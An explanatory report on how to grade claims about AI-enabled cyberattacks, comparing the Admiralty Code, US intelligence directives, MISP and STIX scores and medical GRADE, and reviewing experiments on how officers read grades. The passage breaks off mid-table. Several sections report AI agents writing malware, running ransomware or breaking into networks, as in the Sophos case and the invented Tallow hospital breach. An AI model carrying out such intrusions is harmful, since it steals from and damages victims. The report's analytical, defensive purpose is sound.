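# Grading the reliability of claims about AI-enabled threats

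## What threat claims about AI say and who makes them

A threat claim about AI is a published statement that attackers have used, are using or could use artificial intelligence to cause harm. Many concern computer crime and espionage, including data theft, fraudulent emails and calls, and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Security vendors, which sell protective products and services, publish a great many of these claims, as do the AI labs that develop the models, university researchers and government agencies. Ministers, regulators and heads of security act on the claims, often without seeing the evidence, which may be in a customer's network, a lab's private logs or a classified file.

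Grading a claim means recording how reliable it is and why. Intelligence services have graded their reports for decades with scales such as the Admiralty Code, which rates the source with a letter and the information with a number. But a scale is useful only once the grader knows what kind of claim is being made and whether the people making it could have known whether it was true.

### Six kinds of claim

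The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | Example | What has to hold for it to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Single incident | "In March an intruder used an AI agent to copy a Danish shipping firm's payroll records." | The theft happened, and an AI agent did the copying. |
| Share of attacks | "AI now writes four in ten phishing emails." | Someone can tell AI-written emails from the rest, and counted them within a known set. |
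| Growth rate | "Attacks using AI tripled in a year." | Both counts used the same definition and equally good detection. |
| Attribution to a named actor | "Ruritanian military intelligence ran the chatbot scam against Baltic banks." | The evidence points to that agency, and not just to tools that anyone could copy. |
| Demonstrated capability | "Our test model broke into a simulated hospital network in forty minutes." | The model did it without hidden help, and the simulation resembled a hospital. |
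| Forecast | "By 2028 AI agents will run most ransomware attacks." | Events will settle it, provided the wording is exact enough to be wrong. |

Published articles usually make more than one kind of claim. Jack Alexander, a consultant at the vendor Quorum Cyber, wrote a piece for the professional association ISACA that contains an incident (a spying campaign run largely by AI agents), an attribution (Chinese backing), a growth rate (22.9% more new threat actors than the year before) and a forecast (attackers will turn to abusing companies' own AI agents). Each claim needs its own grade, because the incident could be reliable even if the growth rate is not, or vice versa.

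Readers can also easily mistake evidence of capability for evidence of use. Unit 42, the research arm of the vendor Palo Alto Networks, built an autonomous system called NOVA that confirmed 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects over two months, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). That is good evidence of what such a system can do when well-funded researchers run it, but it does not show whether any criminal has one.

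### What each source can observe

Vendors rely mainly on telemetry, the data that their products automatically collect from customers' machines, such as which programs ran, which files arrived and which servers a computer contacted. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) counts more than 165 trillion security signals and 5.2 billion screened emails a day. But attackers typically use AI on their own computers, before anything reaches the victim, and a phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 625,000 customer organisations, acknowledges that AI assistance is often "invisible in telemetry" and that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any vendor can prove.

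The best case in the Sophos report shows how much luck this takes. In May 2026 the company found an attacker directing about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against well-known security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules. Sophos learned of the operation because the attacker had left the whole development setup on a device inside a customer's network. The malware the attacker later deployed showed no sign of containing AI, so an analyst who had only that malware would have had little reason to mention AI. The agents' notes recorded near-universal success against the security products, but the Sophos analysts did not think the evidence fully supported that.

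Some vendors also monitor criminal forums to see what people sell, buy and argue about. Sophos found advertisements for AI voice bots and a recruiter looking for a prompt engineer. It also found users who thought AI was useless. An advertisement is weak evidence that a product works, and Sophos judged that one seller mentioned Claude, Anthropic's AI model, partly to look modern.

Incident responders, the specialists whom organisations call in after a breach, see far fewer networks but in far more depth. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, a response firm owned by Google. Responders sometimes catch AI at work inside a victim's network. One password-stealing program, QUIETVAULT, checked infected machines for AI command-line tools and, if it found any, gave them a ready-made prompt to search for configuration files. Responders miss activity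 that left no record, or whose record the victim has since deleted. In the company's announcement of the report, Kutscher (2026), a Mandiant vice president, describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days in networks where the standard practice is to keep logs for 90, so the evidence of how they got in is gone by the time anyone looks. Routers and similar devices often cannot run monitoring software. Responders also don't see breaches that the victim never noticed or hired another firm to investigate.

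Only labs can directly see how people use AI, because they can read what people ask their models to do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. But a lab cannot see what people do with a competitor's models, or with a model that an attacker has downloaded and runs privately, and it may never learn whether the code it watched someone write reached a victim. These gaps matter more as downloadable models improve. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

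Academics can run the same test repeatedly under known conditions, which the others mostly can't, but they observe the model in a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, warns that such tests can overstate a model's ability if it happened to train on the test questions, and understate it if the testers fail to draw out everything the model can do.

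Governments receive reports from victims and hold secret intelligence. The NCSC based its November 2026 warning on incidents that organisations in several sectors had reported to it. Such reports leave out victims who didn't notice an attack or chose not to report it. Secret intelligence might fill some of these gaps, since an agency that can read attackers' messages may know things that no vendor could. However, the public usually sees only the agency's conclusions and can't check them against the messages.

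### Indicators, techniques and denominators

Three pieces of vocabulary turn up in almost every threat report, and each bears on what an outsider can check.

An indicator of compromise is a technical trace of an intrusion that other people can look for. It may be the address of a server the attacker used, or a file hash, which is a short string computed from a file's contents that identifies the file. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, explains that defenders use indicators to identify, trace and block malicious activity. Indicators are useful to a grader because people outside the investigation can search their own logs for them and confirm part of the claim. They become outdated as attackers change servers and rewrite code. They also tend to leave the AI part of a claim unconfirmed, since a matching hash proves that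 the malware exists but doesn't show whether a model wrote it. The exception is malware that queries a model during the attack. Sophos describes one such program, LameHug, which requested commands suited to each victim's computer from a hosted model. The traffic to the AI service was one of the few reliable signs.

MITRE ATT&CK is a free public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, based on real intrusions and maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. It lists tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage (such as getting in or moving from one machine to the next), and the techniques used to achieve them. Each technique has a number, so two reports that cite T1566 both mean phishing, even if they describe it differently. The catalogue covers AI less well. Guru and colleagues were able to sort all 13,873 observed actions into it, but found no entry for what they considered most dangerous,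 an AI agent that links the stages of an attack by itself and decides what to do next. A report can therefore map an attack fully onto ATT&CK without showing how much of it AI carried out.

A percentage describes only the group it was calculated from. In the Anthropic data, 560 of the 832 accounts, or 67%, used the model to develop malware. These were banned accounts that the researchers chose because they had enough detail about them, so the figure does not describe hackers in general. Mandiant specifies the group when it reports how intruders got in, giving its figures as shares of the investigations "in which an initial infection vector could be identified". News stories tend to omit qualifications like this.

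### The reports of late 2026

Companies and government agencies publish many threat claims. Sophos cites publications from more than a dozen other companies, most of them from 2026, and THE Journal published a round-up of the research released around a single conference in August. The NCSC issued three warnings within about a month: *Cyber chief* (2026), *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) and, at the start of December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Some published threat analysis is also advertising. *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack* (DeBolt, 2026), which appeared on a security news site, is a sponsored article by the president of the vendor Intel 471.

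These publications seem to disagree about how much AI has changed cyberattacks. In October, CBS News (2026) ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. A few months earlier, Sophos quoted another vendor's view that fears of fully autonomous ransomware were overstated and that less mature groups made only rudimentary use of AI. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reported Microsoft's warning that AI had given attackers the advantage over defenders. The NCSC saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September, but added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. Mandiant declined to call 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

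Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the sources cover different periods. Mandiant described calendar year 2025, Microsoft the twelve months to June 2026, and the NCSC autumn 2026. The threat changed over that time. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) dates the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model to July 2026. According to News Times (2026), the telecoms company Verizon, which concluded in the spring that AI mainly automated familiar techniques, warned that its own assessment might already be obsolete.

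Threat claims also differ because of their wording. "Linked to AI" can cover anything from an attack in which a chatbot polished the ransom note to one that an AI agent ran from start to finish, while "the direct result of AI" covers very little. One report could say that many break-ins were linked to AI, another that few were the direct result of it, and both could be accurate about the same set of break-ins.

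The remaining dispute is about causes, and it is hard to settle with the evidence these sources collect. Attacks may be getting faster because of AI, because criminals are better organised, or both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states more generally that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely let anyone separate AI's contribution from unrelated factors.

### Two ways to be wrong

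A grader can believe a false claim or dismiss a true one. Either mistake can distort a decision that costs real money.

In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the highest-risk software flaws within three days. According to Sophos, the order cited AI as one factor shortening the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. If that claim were false, agencies would be pulling staff off other work and breaking systems with rushed updates to meet a danger that did not exist. That same week, attackers exploited one flaw within 24 hours of the publication of working attack code. This supports the claim about speed without settling whether AI contributed, but a patching deadline depends mainly on the speed.

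The opposite mistake, dismissing a sound warning, is harder to notice. In *Cyber chief* the NCSC warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and called for urgent investment in resilience. A water company could dismiss this as an agency exaggerating the importance of its own subject, and spend its money elsewhere. If the warning was sound, the company would still be running the old systems that attackers would target, and its accounts would show nothing wrong until the attacks came.

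Anyone can avoid one of these errors completely by believing everything or by believing nothing. Keeping both rare requires some measure of how much a given report ought to move one's opinion, and the standard measure is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a grader, before reading a report, gives a claim a 20% chance of being true. That is one chance for and four against, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a report like this one would appear in 80% of the cases where such a claim is true and in 20% of the cases where it is false, a ratio of 4. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio:

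1/4 × 4 = 1

The odds are now even, and the chance is 50%. The report has moved the grader a long way, though not to belief.

A grader can only estimate these percentages, but doing so is useful because it means considering how likely the same report would have been if the claim were false. If a vendor would have issued the same warning either way, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 20%, however vivid the report. The same reasoning applies to evidence against a claim. Suppose investigators search a breached network and find no trace of AI. AI use seldom leaves a trace there, so they would probably have found nothing even if the attacker had relied on it throughout. The ratio is only a little below 1, so the empty search is a poor reason to dismiss the claim.

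## The grading scales in use

Few organisations calculate a likelihood ratio for every report they receive. Most of those that grade reports use a fixed set of labels, the best known of which is the Admiralty Code.

### The Admiralty Code

The usual account is that the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty devised the code during the Second World War. In *Enhance Your Cyber Threat Intelligence with the Admiralty System*, an article for the training company SANS, Murstad and O'Connor put its origin earlier in the century. The code gave reports a uniform style so that officers could compare those describing the same observation, even if they reached the Admiralty weeks or months apart. NATO and the US Army later adopted the code, which is also called the NATO System.

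Manuals define the six letters and six numbers in slightly different words. The definitions below follow *MISP taxonomy format* (Dulaunoy and Iklody, 2025), whose version comes from a US Army manual and NATO documents.

| Source | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a record of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt; valid information most of the time |
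| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubt; has given valid information before |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt; has given valid information before |
| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a record of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the source |

| Information | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Independent sources confirm it; logical in itself; consistent with other information |
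| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed; logical in itself; consistent with other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed; reasonably logical; agrees with some other information |
| 4 | Doubtful | Unconfirmed; possible but not logical; no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed; not logical; other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the information |

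The code requires the grader to judge the source and the information separately, because a source's track record doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true. People in experiments find this rule hard to follow. In their guide, Murstad and O'Connor insist on the separation, but their description of an A source includes checking a malware hash against two or more vendors, which tests the information rather than the source.

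Murstad and O'Connor also warn that a source's letter grade does not carry over from one subject to another. This matters for claims about AI because a vendor may have an excellent record of identifying malware but no record of telling AI-written malware from the rest.

F and 6 are easy to misread as the worst grades because they come at the bottom of their scales. An E means the grader knows something bad about the source, while an F means the grader knows too little to judge it, as is often true of a new research group, however good its work. Similarly, a 5 requires contrary information, but a 6 might go to a post that announces a huge breach and gives no details anyone could check. Murstad and O'Connor also use both grades for material nobody has assessed yet. That is convenient, but readers then can't tell whether a grader tried and failed to judge a report or never opened it.

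A claim needs independent confirmation to earn a 1, even if it is true and comes from an excellent source. A lab's claim about prompts that only it can read will therefore often get a 2 at best. New kinds of attack are also hard to grade. An older NATO standard gave a 6 to information that could not be compared with anything, but the definition of a 4 also includes the absence of other information. Murstad and O'Connor give a 4 to a newly reported software flaw that nobody has confirmed. If novelty is the only objection, 6 seems the better choice, because "doubtful", the label for a 4, implies that the grader has found a reason for doubt.

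### Grading one report

In an invented example, a vendor called Tallow Security reports that in September an AI agent, with no human directing it, broke into a Portuguese hospital group and stole patient records. The hospital group had hired Tallow to investigate.

The grader starts by splitting the report in two, since the theft could be real even if the thief was a person.

Tallow has reported on intrusions for six years. Other firms have usually found its file hashes and server addresses accurate, though it once had to withdraw a report. That leaves minor doubt about its reliability, so as a source on the theft it is graded B. The hospital's own staff had noticed the copying of the records before they hired Tallow, and had told the regulator. Their evidence does not derive from Tallow's, and nothing contradicts the claim of theft, so the information is graded 1 and the claim's combined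 grade is B1.

The claim that the intruder was an AI agent is harder to grade, because Tallow has made this kind of judgement only twice before and nobody outside the company could check either case. Six years of accurate file hashes are a poor guide to whether its analysts can recognise an AI agent, so the letter here is F. Tallow bases the claim on the intruder issuing commands faster than anyone could type and rewriting its own failed scripts within seconds. An ordinary automated tool would explain the speed, but it would less easily explain the rewriting. Other companies have described intrusions run by AI agents, so the claim agrees with some of what is known. The information is graded 3, so the AI part of the report gets F3.

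Grading the whole report B1 would have implied that the hospital had confirmed a claim it knew nothing about, and grading it F3 would have cast doubt on a theft that two parties had seen separately. The grades can also change. If an AI lab found the intruder's account in its own logs, the 3 would become a 1.

Tallow also sells a product that detects AI agents, and the code has no place to record this. A grader who thinks it matters can only adjust the letter. Murstad and O'Connor do something like this when they give a D to an imaginary dark-web informant who has been accurate in the past, because the informant's identity and motives are unclear. Someone who later sees only the D will probably assume the informant has often been wrong.

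### Probability, confidence and descriptions in words

American intelligence agencies also grade their own conclusions. Their practice changed after the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which stated levels of confidence without explaining them and proved badly wrong. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of whether analysts were expressing uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued a directive, ICD 203, in 2007. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), ties two sets of terms to percentages. Analysts may use either set, but the directive strongly discourages mixing them.

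| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the basis for an estimate is, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and how well the analyst understands the subject. Anyone can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst might also put the chance that an unfamiliar gang uses AI at 50%, but with low confidence because there is almost no evidence. An analyst with little faith in the evidence can't sensibly call anything 99% certain.

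ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. On the Tallow report, an analyst might write: "An AI agent likely directed the theft. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one company's reading of logs that nobody else has seen." The directive doesn't define its confidence levels. The agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but have disagreed about the criteria for each.

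A companion directive, ICD 206, covers sources. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, as it is titled, has no letter or number grades for reliability. Analysts must cite their sources, preferably the most original one available, and describe in words whatever affects a source's quality. They may mention factors such as access, expertise, the age of the information, possible deception, motivation and possible bias. The directive also strongly encourages an overall summary of the sources, explaining which matter most and which meaningfully support or contradict one another.

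A description of Tallow might read: "Tallow is a security company that investigated the breach and had full access to the hospital's logs. It is usually accurate on intrusions but untested on identifying AI agents. It sells a product against such agents." This takes longer to write than F3, and nobody can sort a thousand reports by it. But it states the commercial interest, so readers can give that interest less weight than the analyst did.

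The public rarely benefits from these descriptions, because ICD 206 orders agencies to remove sourcing information from any covered product before releasing it publicly. If a US agency's public warning about AI-enabled attacks lists no sources, its analysts may still have had them, but outsiders cannot check them. In December 2024, ODNI extended its citation rules by issuing a standard for citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that the standard also covers services powered by AI.

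### Turning the grades into numbers

Security teams exchange more reports than anyone could read, so they want grades that software can sort and filter. MISP, a free platform for sharing threat information, lets users attach the Admiralty grades as tags. The tag for a 3 is `admiralty-scale:information-credibility="3"`. Each tag has a score from 0 to 100. STIX, a common language for passing threat intelligence between computers, has a general confidence value with the same range. *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), published by OASIS, the industry body that maintains the standard, contains a table for converting the Admiralty information-credibility grades to that value.

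| Information grade | MISP score | STIX value | STIX range for this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Confirmed by other sources | 100 | 90 | 80–100 |
| 2 Probably true | 75 | 70 | 60–79 |
| 3 Possibly true | 50 | 50 | 40–59 |
| 4 Doubtful | 25 | 30 | 20–39 |
| 5 Improbable | 0 | 10 | 0–19 |
| 6 Truth cannot be judged | 50 | none | none |

Dulaunoy co-chairs the OASIS committee responsible for STIX, so the two groups are hardly unaware of each other, even though their numbers differ. Most of the differences are small, and only the one in the last row matters.

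In the scheme that Dulaunoy and Iklody describe, a 6 scores the same as a 3, and an F source scores 50, the same as a C. Software that ranks sources by score will therefore put an unknown source above a D, whose record is at least partly good. This has some merit, because a low score for unknown sources would bury the first warning from a newcomer. But a score of 50 is a judgment about the source, and the grader who chose F declined to make one. STIX leaves the value out, which is more faithful to the grade, but a filter that shows only reports above some number could then drop the unrated ones without anyone noticing. MISP also adds a seventh source grade, G, for deliberate deception, and scores it 0, the same as an E.

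STIX has no conversion table for the Admiralty letters that grade a source's reliability. The threat intelligence tool developer dogesec complains that STIX has no simple, standard way to represent a full Admiralty grade. Individual products can still show the two parts of the grade separately. OpenCTI, a platform for storing and analysing threat intelligence, displays a source's reliability beside a confidence number that represents the credibility of the information.

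The larger problem with STIX is that it uses one number for several scales. The specification includes tables for a simple none/low/medium/high scale, ICD 203's probability words and the Admiralty grades, and software must use these tables to display the value on any of those scales. Suppose an analyst marks the Tallow claim "low" on the simple scale, meaning that the evidence is thin. STIX stores this as 15. A colleague's software, set to show Admiralty grades, has to display 15 as a 5, "improbable", which by definition means that other information contradicts the claim. No other information contradicts the Tallow claim, and the grader above gave it a 3. The conversion can also overstate the support for a claim. "High" is stored as 85, which the colleague's software displays as a 1, "confirmed by other sources", even if nobody has confirmed the claim.

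Putting ICD 203's likelihood terms on a confidence scale also removes the separation ODNI wanted between likelihood and confidence, because "likely" and "fairly confident" can become the same number. The percentage bands differ too. A 92% probability is "very likely" in the directive but "almost certain" in the STIX table, and 57% is "likely" in the directive but "roughly even chance" in the table.

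Finally, the scales differ in who assigns the grade. In the Admiralty Code, someone other than the source grades the source. OASIS defines the STIX confidence value as the creator's confidence in the correctness of their own data. If Tallow publishes its findings in STIX with a confidence of 90, Tallow has graded its own findings.

### GRADE in medicine

The scales described so far depend heavily on who is reporting and how well the report fits what is already known. Medicine uses a scale called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which starts from how researchers did their studies. An international working group began developing it in 2000. Reviewers use it to rate the certainty of the combined evidence on one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, as high, moderate, low or very low.

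Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, because assigning patients to treatments by chance makes the groups comparable. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only watch what happens, normally starts at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons:

- **Risk of bias**: the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results.
- **Inconsistency**: the studies disagree by more than chance would explain.
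- **Indirectness**: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question.
- **Imprecision**: there are too few patients or events to pin down the size of the effect.
- **Publication bias**: studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large.

Several of these reasons fit claims about AI well. For example, the results from Unit 42's NOVA system are only indirect evidence about criminals. It is also reasonable to suspect publication bias, because vendors have little reason to announce an intrusion in which they found no AI. GRADE's starting point fits less well. Nobody can randomly assign criminals to use AI, so nearly all evidence about real attacks would start at low. GRADE also helps little with a single incident. Establishing whether an AI agent robbed a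 particular hospital requires logs, and even a flawless trial of AI agents elsewhere could not settle it.

### Financial interest and open evidence

None of these scales has a dedicated field for a source's financial interest. ICD 203 and ICD 206 come closest because they allow an analyst to describe a source's motivation or possible bias, but neither requires any mention of money. Reviewers using GRADE may suspect publication bias when the evidence consists of a few small industry-funded trials. MISP and STIX allow extensions, so users could add such a field, but other organisations' software might ignore it.

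The scales also have no field for whether outsiders can inspect the evidence. Under ICD 206, readers should be able to find and retrieve the sources, but this applies only to readers inside the intelligence agencies. A STIX file can link an indicator to the observed data behind it, so a company can share its evidence if it wants to. But a confidence value of 90 looks the same whether or not the company has attached its logs.

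| Scale | Records | Omits | Financial interest | Whether outsiders can inspect the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiralty Code | Reliability of the source; credibility of the information | The reasons for either grade | No field | No field |
| ICD 203 | Probability of a judgement; confidence in its basis | Definitions of the confidence levels | Optional, as motivation or possible bias | No field |
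| ICD 206 | Origin and quality of sources, in words | A rating that software could sort | Optional, as motivation or possible bias | Citations for internal readers only |
| MISP's Admiralty tags | Both Admiralty grades, with scores | A distinct score for "cannot be judged" | No field | No field |
| STIX 2.1 confidence | The creator's confidence in its own data | The source letter | No field | No field, though data can be attached |
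| GRADE | Certainty of all the evidence on a question, with reasons | The reliability of a particular source | No field; may count towards publication bias | No field |

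## How the scales fail in practice

Under the Admiralty Code, one person reads a report and grades it with a letter and a number. Another person, who may never see the evidence, then has to decide what that grade means. Researchers have tested both steps since the 1960s, mostly on army officers and intelligence analysts, and have found problems with each.

### The pull towards B2

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of the grades that reports received during a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had a grade. Of the grades that staff assigned, 87% paired a letter with the number of the same rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on down to F6), and 74% were B2.

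Letters and numbers can reasonably match, because good sources do tend to supply true information. The concentration on B2 is more worrying, since a grade given to 74% of reports can't do much to separate them. Suppose half the reports in such an exercise were true. Even if every true report got a B2, 48% of the false ones must have got it too. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.48, or about 2, so a B2 raises the chance that a report is true from 50% to 68% at best. The grade could have been more informative if most of the reports were true, but Samet doesn't say what share were.

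Irwin and Mandel (2019), who study judgement in intelligence work, think B2 appeals to graders who may have to answer for their grades because it presents the source as trustworthy and the information as useful without making the grader look overconfident or uncritical. A grader assessing a well-known vendor's report about AI attacks faces the same temptation. An A would look naive, a C would seem to slight a respected company, and a 1 requires confirmation that the grader probably doesn't have.

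Irwin and Mandel also criticise the criteria as imprecise. A source graded B gives valid information "most of the time", which could mean 60% of the time or 95%. The definitions of C and D both say that the source has given valid information before, so they differ only in whether the grader has "some" or "significant" doubt.

Baker and Mace later tested whether a decision diagram, a sequence of simple questions that led to a grade, would help officers on an intelligence course grade reports. The officers' letters differed from the instructors' about 15% of the time, and their numbers differed 49% of the time. Those who used the diagram did no better than the others. Other aids might still work, but this result suggests that the complexity of the full instructions is not the only problem.

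The letter may also affect the number. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) cites 1978 work by Miron and colleagues suggesting that graders use the source's reliability as a clue to the information's credibility, but not the reverse. If so, a reader who treats the B and the 2 on a vendor's report as separate reasons to trust it could be counting the vendor's reputation twice.

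### What readers take a grade to mean

Samet's own experiment was about the second step. The participants were 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence officers' course, 21 of whom had used the code before they enrolled. In one task, they imagined a report, marked with a letter or a number, that the enemy would attack their camp the next day, and said how likely the attack was.

The officers' answers for the same grade varied widely. They ranged from 40% to 80% both for a report from a "fairly reliable" source (C) and for a "possibly true" report (3). Even for a report "confirmed by other sources" (1), they ranged from 70% to 100%. Of the 49 people who attended both sessions, Samet excluded 12 for giving incoherent answers, so officers in general may disagree more than this.

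Some of the disagreement over letters is reasonable because a letter describes only the source. An officer who thinks attacks are rare should give a report of one a lower probability than an officer who expects them daily. Disagreement over the numbers can't be justified this way because, as Samet explains the army's scale, the number stands for the probability that the reported fact is true given everything else known.

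In the invented Tallow case, the claim that an AI agent carried out the hospital theft got an F3. One minister could read the 3 to mean that the claim is slightly more likely false than true, another could read it to mean that the claim is probably true, and both readings would be consistent with the scale.

MISP gives a report rated 5 a score of 0, whereas Samet's officers on average gave such a report a 21% chance of being true. MISP's scores are not probabilities, but a filter that drops everything scored near zero would drop reports that these officers thought had about a one-in-five chance of being true.

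Individual officers were more consistent with themselves, and their answers did not shift significantly when they repeated the tasks two weeks later. But Kelly and colleagues report that Samet also found inconsistencies between tasks. In another task, the officers saw two reports, each predicting an attack on a different camp, and chose the camp more likely to be attacked. An officer might choose the camp with the A3 report over the one with the C1 report, but give C1 the higher probability when judging the grades one at a time. About a third of the comparisons were either inconsistent in this way or ambiguous because the officer had given both grades the same probability.

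### The weight of the letter and the number

Samet also asked the officers to give a probability for each of the 25 combinations of a letter from A to E and a number from 1 to 5. The table shows their average answers as percentages, rounded to the nearest five.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| **2** | 85 | 80 | 75 | 65 | 55 |
| **3** | 75 | 65 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
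| **4** | 55 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| **5** | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 |

Changing the accuracy rating from 1 to 5 lowered the officers' answers by 61 percentage points on average, or about 15 per step. Changing the source's reliability rating from A to E lowered them by 28, or 7 per step. Two steps of source reliability therefore changed the answers about as much as one step of accuracy. For example, A3 and C2 both averaged 74% before rounding. A confirmed story from an unreliable source (E1) averaged 75%, while an improbable one from an excellent source (A5) averaged 38%.

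Readers in Samet's experiment relied more on the number than on the letter, which makes sense because the number is about the claim itself. But the number was also the harder part to assign in the earlier study by Baker and Mace, whose officers got it wrong about half the time by their instructors' standard. Graders may not notice this difficulty, since Samet's officers split 18 to 19 on whether the letter or the number was easier to judge.

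The army manual told graders to judge the source's reliability (the letter) and the report's credibility (the number) independently. To test whether officers thought of them that way, Samet gave 37 officers one half of a grade and asked how likely each value of the other half was. Ten treated the halves as unrelated and thought all six numbers equally likely whatever the letter. The rest expected the two to match, so that a C would go with a 3. Samet considered the majority's answer quite reasonable, and that seems right, since two things can be judged separately and still be related. If a "completely reliable" source were as likely to send an improbable report as a confirmed one, it would be unclear in what sense it was reliable.

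More recent work has not reproduced the two-for-one pattern. Kelly and colleagues showed grades to 74 intelligence analysts from Canada and Britain and to 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. The letter and the number had effects of similar size. The analysts rated E1 as slightly more accurate than A5, but they rated A3 about the same as C1 and C5 about the same as E3. The public's accuracy ratings did not differ significantly within any of the three pairs.

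Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's officers may have relied more on the number because they had a concrete report to think about, an attack on a camp, whereas the sliders came with no report. The labels may also matter, though neither experiment tested this. The newer NATO scale calls a 1 "completely credible", while Samet's called it "confirmed by other sources". It is easier to imagine an unreliable source whose story others have confirmed than one whose story is completely credible.

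The wording of the question also mattered. When Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts favoured the grade with the better letter in all three pairs, and the public did so in two, even though the question was about the information and not the source. An official who asks staff "Do you trust this report?" may therefore hear mostly about the vendor's reputation, and might get a different answer by asking "Is this claim true?"

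### Conflicting grades

Grades whose letter and number conflict, such as A5 and E1, appear to be hard to interpret. In 2023, Mandel and colleagues reported two small experiments, with 57 participants in total, in which analysts who saw the same grade twice gave more consistent answers when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they conflicted.

Kelly and colleagues, including Mandel, suspected that the scoring rule had produced this result. People give A1 a figure near 100 and E5 one near 0, and the rule tended to give pairs of answers near the ends of the scale lower error scores than pairs near the middle. Answers for A1 and E5 would therefore look consistent whether or not those ratings were easier to interpret. The team devised a new rule that counts a given change as a somewhat larger error near the ends.

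The effect disappeared under the new rule. Among the 74 analysts, grades whose halves agreed fully now had the most error, and grades that conflicted mildly, such as A3, had the least. The pattern was much the same when the team rescored the 2023 data, with an average error of 0.20 for mild conflict, 0.23 for strong conflict and 0.30 for full agreement.

The new rule is also biased, because it is slightly harsh on extreme answers. A fairer comparison uses only grades that people place near the middle of the scale. In the 2023 data, C3 had an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. These results favour the original idea, but the sample was small and only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant, so the question is still open. A grader who believes that a good source has sent an improbable report therefore has no solid reason to soften the A5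 for fear of confusing people.

Training seems to make only a limited difference. About 62% of the analysts already knew the scales, compared with 13% of the public, but the two groups responded in broadly similar ways. Kelly and colleagues caution that an experienced analyst is not necessarily an expert in the Admiralty Code.

### Marking the reasoning in a report

ODNI's directive ICD 203 sets standards for how analysts should describe sources, express uncertainty and argue. ODNI staff also use them to grade finished reports, giving 0 to 3 points for each standard. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, examined whether the standards were suitable for this. According to Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, they found that evaluations could vary widely and that raters needed training to calibrate their marks.

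In a later, larger experiment, *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) recruited 15 people with experience of marking university essays to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters used a lightly adapted version of ODNI's marking scheme, with eight of the nine standards. They first spent two hours practising on sample reports and settling their differences. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the raters' total scores match perfectly. For groups, the figure describes the reliability of the group's average score.

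| Raters | Agreement | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | Poor |
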